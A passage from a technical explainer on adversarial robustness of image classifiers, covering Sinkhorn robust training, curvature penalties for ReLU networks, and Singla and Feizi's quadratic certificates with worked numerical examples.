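Wang and colleagues also prove that their training algorithm comes within an error e of the best solution using about 1/e² samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. The proof assumes that the loss is convex in the weights, which is not true of deep networks, so for a deep ReLU network the duality is proved but the training is a heuristic. Wang and colleagues report better results than Wasserstein training in experiments that included adversarial classification. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Control Based on Sinkhorn Ambiguity Sets* (2025) and *Sinkhorn Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Control*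 (2026) apply the idea to control engineering.

### Penalising bends near each image

Training can also penalise curvature in the loss. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2019) penalise an estimate of the curvature at each training image, and Qin and colleagues (2019) penalise how far the loss departs from a linear approximation near each image. Singla and Feizi describe the gain from these penalties as empirical and the resulting robustness as similar to that from adversarial training.

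For ReLU, the estimate must compare gradients at two points, because the activation's second derivative is zero wherever it exists. Starting from −0.1, a step of 0.05 leaves ReLU's slope unchanged, while a step of 0.2 crosses the kink and changes the slope by 1. The step length therefore determines which kinks the penalty can detect. Training can't remove the kink from ReLU, but it can shrink the weights that multiply it or move it away from the images.

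A local-linearity penalty measures the largest error E that the tangent plane makes within distance ε of the image. If we knew E exactly, it would give a certificate for any activation:

worst loss within ε ≤ ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖ + E

But finding E is itself an inner maximisation. In the ReLU example with ε = 0.5, E is 0.4, but gradient ascent finds 0 because it starts at −0.1, where the gradient is zero. Random starting points help in one dimension, since 40% of them would land beyond the kink, but they don't prove that the estimate is correct.

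These penalties can make a ReLU network harder to attack, but they cannot show that γ is large enough for a single peak. Bai and colleagues (2025) and Yu and colleagues (2026) build on adversarial training instead in their training experiments.

### Quadratic bounds for two-layer ReLU networks

Singla and Feizi's certificate for ReLU networks requires neither noise nor smoothness. It bounds each ReLU above and below with parabolas over the range of inputs that the unit can receive within a ball around the image. For a range from −1 to 1, the upper parabola is (z + 1)²/4, which is 0.25 too high at zero, compared with 0.5 for the best straight line.

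Each unit's input is a linear function of the image, so adding up the parabolas gives a quadratic function of the image that never exceeds the score gap. The label can't change before this quadratic reaches zero. Finding its nearest zero means minimizing a quadratic objective under one quadratic constraint, which can be done efficiently even when the quadratic isn't convex.

The method must fix the ball's radius in advance, so it tries different values. If the nearest zero is outside the ball, the whole ball is safe and the radius can grow. Otherwise the radius must shrink. Singla and Feizi's written description reverses these two cases, apparently by mistake.

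On MNIST, the mean certified radius was 21% larger than CROWN's for a random wrong label, and the lead was slightly smaller for the runner-up label. The calculation took 2.3 to 3.6 seconds per image, compared with about 0.2 seconds for the curvature certificate on smooth networks of the same size.

The method doesn't extend directly to deeper networks, because a second layer of parabolas would turn the quadratic into a polynomial of degree four, and the efficient solution would no longer apply. For deep ReLU networks, current verifiers such as α,β-CROWN use straight-line bounds and branching instead.
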